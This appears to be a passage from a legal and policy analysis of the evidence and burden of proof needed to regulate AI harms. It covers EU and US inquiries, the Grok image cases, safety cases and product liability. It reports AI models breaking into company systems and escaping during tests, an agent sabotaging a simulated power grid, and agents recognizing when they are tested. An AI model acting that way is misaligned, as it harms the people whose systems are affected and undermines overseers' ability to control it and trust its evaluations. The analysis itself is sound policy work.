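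As a second step, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

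None of these questions required evidence that anyone had broken the law. US agencies have similar freedom. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate merely on suspicion that the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not." The US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own demands for documents on October 14, according to an Axios report listed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

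In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The threshold for this step depends on what the Commission investigates. For an AI system such as a chatbot app, the 2026 regulation lets the AI Office open an investigation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. Articles 90 to 93, which cover the underlying models, set no such standard. In either case, the Commission must look for a breach of the rules rather than for harm. A careless risk assessment might lead to no harm, and a company might cause harm even after assessing the risks carefully.

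Stronger measures are still some way off. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only" sent requests for information, and Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can act on a serious and substantiated concern. The scientific panel could prompt an evaluation with a formal alert. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's experts have told the Commission that leading companies are building more powerful models with inadequate security. But such a general worry is probably too vague to count as a concrete, identifiable risk.

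Some critics want the Commission to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter in which three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the Commission to use every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. This second request may matter more, because the Commission has the legal power to demand evidence but also needs staff who can judge its quality.

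### The research exemption

The companies' best defense may be that the Act does not cover the break-ins, which happened during tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service." Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping.

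A Commission official who spoke anonymously took the opposite view, saying that the Commission will not police tests as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but a weaker argument that the Act already contains one. The exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market and does not mention the effects of a test. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions," but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well, because the developer meant to keep the model inside a simulation.

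The Commission has at least two better arguments. One is that the exemption ends when a model goes on sale, so it would not protect later tests of that model. The exemption could therefore cover some models in an incident but not others. Another is that Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from their "development" as well as from their sale or use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the breach would be the company's poor preparation for the test. The Commission would still have to explain how a duty can cover development when the exemption excludes it. A court might reconcile the two by applying the duty only to companies that already sell such models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

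This dispute is about whether the Act applies. If it does not, the Commission could lose even with logs that prove beyond doubt that a model broke into a company's systems.

### Sexualized images made by Grok

Regulators acted much faster against Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot on January 10 and 11. The UK regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop on January 16, and the European Commission opened proceedings under its law on online platforms on January 26.

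None of these authorities needed a relative risk or a study of users, because the images were both the harm and the evidence of it. A sexual image of a child is illegal whether or not anyone can show that it made the child ill, and a realistic sexual image of an adult who did not consent violates that person's privacy and dignity. Much of this happened in public posts, so investigators could also see who had asked for an image and what Grok had produced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days.

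The EU's 2026 regulation addresses the remaining questions of which images were illegal and whether the companies had done enough to prevent them. Its new ban, which took effect on December 2, covers sexual material involving children and realistic, nonconsensual images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. The ban generally doesn't cover pictures that put someone in an ordinary bikini, so the estimate of 3 million is not a count of images that would now break this rule.

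A company violates the ban if it sells a system intended to make such material. It also violates the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This threshold suits AI unusually well. A single image may not be enough to meet it, but a tester can send similar requests many times and show that the result recurs, without waiting for a victim to come forward.

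The regulation requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" prohibited images but sets no maximum failure rate, and testing cannot settle how good the safeguards must be. By the rule of three, a system that refuses all of 1,000 test requests could still produce up to 3,000 such images in a million similar requests. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The AI Office will therefore have to compare a system's failures with those of its competitors, as in a vehicle recall.

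## Who should have to prove what

A threshold sets how strong the evidence must be, but someone also has to supply that evidence, and loses if it is inconclusive. Suppose a good study finds that a chatbot's users have 1.5 times the usual risk of a suicidal crisis. Under the limits Dawid and colleagues derived, the probability that the chatbot caused a particular user's crisis is then between 33% and 100%. On this evidence, a user who had to prove that the probability is above 50% would lose, and so would a developer who had to prove that it is 50% or lower.

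### Why the accuser usually has the burden

Courts normally put the burden of proof on the plaintiff, and the Benzene case put it on the regulator. One reason is that a verdict or a ban takes something away from somebody, so whoever asks for it should have to justify it. Another is that if every allegation of danger forced a company to prove its product safe, rivals and critics could make it run study after study at almost no expense to themselves. The accuser's claim is also easier to prove, because one well-documented break-in is enough to show that an agent can break into computers, but harmless runs can't show that it never will, however many there are.

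The default works badly when the accuser can't obtain the evidence. The American Law Institute notes that population studies are expensive and slow, so some plaintiffs have to go to court long before anyone has done the research. Courts and legislatures have responded to such problems by moving some or all of the burden of proof to the company.

### Approval before sale

Drug law moves the burden of proof furthest. Even without any sign of harm, a company that wants to sell a drug must give the FDA comprehensive evidence from clinical trials. If that evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market.

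*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) recommends a similar combination for AI, with strict review before release and lawsuits afterward. Even a careful review of a drug misses dangers that appear only when a larger and more varied population takes it. The US Supreme Court has observed that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers have better access to information about their own. Lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to keep looking for dangers after approval. Sharkey also accepts that a regulator may not yet know enough about AI to write good safety requirements, and suggests that lawsuits could serve in their place until it does.

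Drug approval doesn't transfer easily to AI, though, because no trial could cover everything people might do with a chatbot. A company tests a drug on patients with a particular disease at a particular dose, whereas people use the same chatbot to write code and to talk about suicide.

### Safety cases

A safety case deals with this problem by specifying how the system will be used. The developer makes a structured argument, based on evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use, and reviewers look for the weakest step. A safety case for a coding agent might argue that few of its tasks give it a chance to break into a system, that it rarely takes that chance, and that a monitor would catch most attempts. The developer needs separate evidence for each of these claims.

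Most steps also rest on assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and defend them to independent experts. The paper lists three for tests of an existing model: the testers have thought of every important way it could cause harm, their simplified tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and they have drawn out the model's full abilities. Forecasts about future models rest on seven more, including that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop.

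Here too, the burden of proof arises when the developer wants to proceed, and the developer can meet it only by defending its assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart want development to halt if a test reveals unacceptable danger or if the defense is inadequate. For high-risk systems, they say the assumptions should hold with "very high probability." This standard is hard to meet. If a safety case needs ten independent assumptions and each is 90% likely, the chance that all ten hold is 35%. For a 95% chance overall, each would have to be about 99.5% likely.

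Barnett and Thiergart themselves think that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions, especially for models that act on their own. Applied strictly today, the rule would probably amount to a pause on high-risk systems. People who want a pause should argue for one directly, since otherwise developers will write safety cases that no reviewer could accept. But requiring developers to publish their assumptions would be useful even without requiring them to halt, because regulators could see what a clean test result doesn't cover. Publishing the assumptions also takes little work compared with running the tests.

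### When one of several wrongdoers caused the harm

Section 28(b) of the *Restatement* shifts the burden of proof for a narrower reason. It applies when a plaintiff sues everyone who wrongfully exposed them to a risk and proves that at least one of those defendants caused the harm, but cannot reasonably be expected to prove which. Each defendant must then prove that it did not cause the harm.

The American Law Institute gives the example of Abby, who worked in a laboratory with two solvents containing different toxic chemicals and later developed a disease. Each chemical multiplies the risk of the disease by 10, and they act in different ways. If their effects add up, each chemical produces 9 extra cases for every case that would have happened anyway. The chance that the first solvent caused Abby's disease is then 9 in 19, or 47%, and the chance for the second is the same. Abby cannot prove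 her case against either manufacturer, although there is a 95% chance that one of them is responsible. Without section 28(b), each manufacturer would escape liability because the other's solvent might have caused the disease.

To rebut the claim, a manufacturer needs evidence about its own solvent, such as records showing that Abby hardly used it. Statistics alone cannot be enough, because every manufacturer could then point to the 53% chance that it was not responsible, and the rule would be useless.

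The rule might help someone who confided in two carelessly designed chatbots and could prove that at least one had caused a crisis. But it helps Abby because nearly all the likely causes are defendants, so it would not help if the competing explanation were loneliness or an earlier illness. It would also be hard to use after a cyberattack if the attacker could have downloaded any of several models. The victim would have to show that one of those models caused the harm and that every developer had acted wrongfully.

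### When the failure itself is evidence

If a soda bottle explodes in a customer's hand, many US courts let the jury infer a defect without expert evidence of the flaw. This rule, called the malfunction doctrine, applies when a product fails in a way that normally points to a defect. In its usual form, it satisfies only the customer's burden of production. The manufacturer can respond with evidence that the customer dropped the bottle, and the jury may believe the manufacturer.

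Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar rule for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. If a model encourages a user to commit suicide, or agrees with the delusions of an obviously psychotic user, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what it did wrong. Ramakrishnan suggests two possible definitions of a malfunction: behavior that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety. A judge could go further and make the developer prove that it took reasonable care.

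One practical reason for the proposal is that plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses, since many outside experts used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability partly because product liability cannot cover some important dangers, such as a model that escapes during internal testing.

A model's failure is good evidence that its developer was careless only if careful developers' models fail that way much less often. Suppose 10% of developers are careless, all developers have the same number of users, and a careless developer's model encourages suicide 100 times as often as a careful developer's. If a model encourages suicide, there is then about a 92% chance that its developer was careless. If carelessness only triples the rate, the chance is 25%. Propensity tests could help a court distinguish these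 cases by comparing how often the model and its competitors fail in this way.

The doctrine also leaves the plaintiff to prove that the carelessness itself caused the injury. If a developer skipped a safety test, the plaintiff has to show that running it would have prevented the injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this may be very difficult because AI systems are so opaque, so he prefers strict liability, under which plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness.

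Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor went overboard, and the crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after they had last seen him. The captain made no attempt to rescue him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court made the defendant pay full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient was negligently given an overdose of a drug and developed a fatal lung disease. The appeals court accepted that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular accident, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. The inference is much weaker for a suicidal crisis in someone with a long history of them, because such crises often happen without any negligence.

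In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey see less need for new rules. They argue that a court can often judge whether a developer acted reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the model reached its answer.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. It counts software as a product and covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as well as physical injury. A claimant has to show that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect or than the law required, but does not have to show carelessness.

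The claimant still starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. The company can demand evidence from the claimant too, possibly including medical records. Article 10 adds several presumptions, all of which the company may rebut.

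| What the court presumes | What triggers the presumption | How a chatbot company might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Prove by other evidence that the chatbot was safe enough |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Prove that other safeguards made it just as safe |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Prove that the reply was appropriate in its full context |
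| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Prove that something else caused the crisis |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely | Prove that the chatbot was safe enough or did not cause the crisis |

The presumption of a causal link could matter most for chatbots. If a court finds a chatbot defective because it encourages self-harm, a user who then harms themselves has suffered the kind of damage the defect typically causes, so the company has to show that the chatbot was not the cause. A study that found a relative risk of 1.5 would not be enough to show that.

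The effect of the last presumption depends on what "likely" means. In Ireland, a civil claimant only has to show that a fact is more likely than not, so the presumption adds little unless "likely" means something less than that. In Germany, the judge must usually be closer to fully convinced, so the presumption would make claims easier to prove even if "likely" meant just over 50%.

Mondaq's *Defective by design* summarizes two earlier rulings by the EU's highest court that also let claimants prove a defect with less direct evidence. In 2015, the court held that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. This reasoning suits AI well because users of the same version of a chatbot use the same model. In a 2017 vaccine case, the court let national judges infer a defect and a causal link from serious,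 specific and consistent evidence, even without a scientific consensus.

The directive also lets a company escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Developers often don't know what a model will do until they test it, so they may raise this defense frequently. But the defense depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer that skipped a standard test could not rely on its own ignorance.

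The directive has gaps, however. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal," so a company that deletes chat logs after 30 days may have nothing to disclose. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it after the break-in by OpenAI's models. If a prototype destroyed a person's files during a test, even that person's claim might fail, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service.

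The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants an act that covers testing and development, which could close the gap for prototypes. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That only partly answers them, since the AI Act does not give injured people a right to compensation.

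### Bills in the US Congress

Federal liability rules for AI were still proposals in early October 2026. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Logs often show who caused a break-in, so the effect of such a bill would depend largely on whether victims must also prove carelessness. Hawley's call for regulation was at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted another bill, which would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

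In September, Senate negotiators were considering something closer to a burden of production. Developers would have a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, and the commerce secretary could ask them for proof that they were meeting it (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block a model's release (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The government would probably then have the burden of persuading a judge. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), so a weak federal duty could leave some people with less protection than they have now.

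### Arguments for moving the burden

Developers hold the chat logs, usage figures and models, and can run tests that outsiders cannot. An injured user may have only their own conversations. If the user has the whole burden of proof, the developer can benefit from not running tests or keeping records.

Ramakrishnan describes how the need to prove causation can encourage companies to release models for download, which is riskier than running them on their own servers. A company can log what users do with a model on its servers, but not what people do with a model they have downloaded. If a criminal uses a downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model it was, so the company that released it is less likely to be held liable.

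A presumption against companies that withhold evidence reduces their incentive to withhold it. To remove that incentive, the law would also have to specify which tests companies must run and how long they must keep their records.

### Arguments against moving it

Opponents are right that nobody can prove perfect safety, but a developer can sometimes prove that a risk is below a stated limit. By the rule of three, 300,000 runs without a failure would show that the failure rate is probably no higher than 1 in 100,000 in similar tasks.

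Proving that a chatbot doesn't harm its users is much harder. Suppose it has no effect on psychosis, which 30 in 100,000 people develop each year. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase in risk, the developer would have to follow about 1.6 million users and 1.6 million similar non-users for a year. A start-up with 50,000 users could not run this study.

Even affordable studies are a heavier burden for small companies. A $5 million study costs 5 cents per user for a company with 100 million users, but $100 per user for a start-up with 50,000. The Product Liability Directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. But a business that builds a commercial product on an exempt open-source model is liable for damage from defects in the model, even if it knows little about how the original developers trained it.

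Delaying a release can also lead to injuries. If a new chatbot would prevent 500 self-harm injuries a year, a two-year approval process would lead to 1,000 more injuries. A regulator may give too little weight to the people an earlier release would have protected, because nobody can identify them.

Companies may also stop looking for problems, since a test that reveals a danger can expose them to punitive damages, as Ramakrishnan warns. If the burden of proof moves to the company, it has to run some tests to defend itself, but it may run only the ones it expects to pass. A regulator could choose the tests itself or require independent ones. Ramakrishnan also suggests making companies pay extra damages if they fail to investigate or disclose harm, but doubts that changing liability alone would be enough.

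### Dividing the burden

A middle position divides the burden of proof into stages. The regulator must first show a credible signal of danger, and the developer must then produce evidence. The regulator keeps the burden of persuasion unless the possible harm is grave or irreversible.

The first stage protects companies from baseless demands. A credible signal might be a test failure that others can reproduce, or a pattern in incident reports that holds up when the individual cases are reviewed. By Anthropic's account, officials had described the Fable 5 bypass only verbally. Under this procedure, they would have had to document it before the company had to respond.

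Some signals will still be false, so the first demand on a developer should be cheap to meet. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 combinations of chatbot and harm, and 50 harmless ones produce a signal. If developers only have to hand over existing records and test results, at $200,000 per response, the false alarms cost $10 million. If each false alarm requires a new $20 million study, they cost $1 billion. The regulator should therefore ask for new research only when existing evidence leaves a serious question open.

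Developers should not be free to choose which evidence they hand over. The outside review of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents. Developers should have to produce evidence about such incidents and give independent experts access to the logs. If a developer refuses, the regulator should be able to presume that the missing evidence is unfavorable, much as a court may presume a defect under the directive.

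If the developer cooperates and it is still unclear whether the behavior causes harm, the regulator may still be able to act, because a warning can require a probability of harm far below 50%. A low threshold achieves much of what people want from shifting the burden of persuasion to the developer. Whether the regulator must show that the probability of harm is above 1% or the developer must show that it is below 1% changes the decision only when the evidence cannot show which is true. For most harms, the regulator can wait in those cases for better evidence before acting.

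Waiting for more evidence is harder to defend when the harm would be irreversible. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that, for this reason, international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. Their argument supports acting under uncertainty, but it does not by itself settle who should have to prove what.

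A better reason to move the burden of persuasion is that lawsuits cannot deter harms larger than a company can pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage with one release and $5 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2024 that detailed regulation might be premature, but now considers it urgent to regulate models before release because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

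"Grave or irreversible" would need a narrow definition. Every death is irreversible, so on a literal reading a developer would have to prove its chatbot safe after any credible report linking it to a suicide. California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, would be a better starting point. Slow harms spread over millions of users could also exceed that threshold, but there is less reason to make developers prove safety in those cases, because a regulator can tighten its rules as evidence accumulates.

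The agent that sabotaged a simulated power grid would probably meet the definition. Before anyone used it to control a real grid, its developer would have to persuade the regulator that the probability of sabotage was below the threshold. The developer could run more realistic tests, or redesign the system so that the agent cannot issue commands without human approval. If the agent usually recognizes tests, even a clean test record may not persuade the regulator, which would then keep the agent out of the grid. This might be a mistake, but the developer would lose only one use of its product. If the developer had to prove the whole model safe for every use, the same uncertainty could keep the model off the market entirely.
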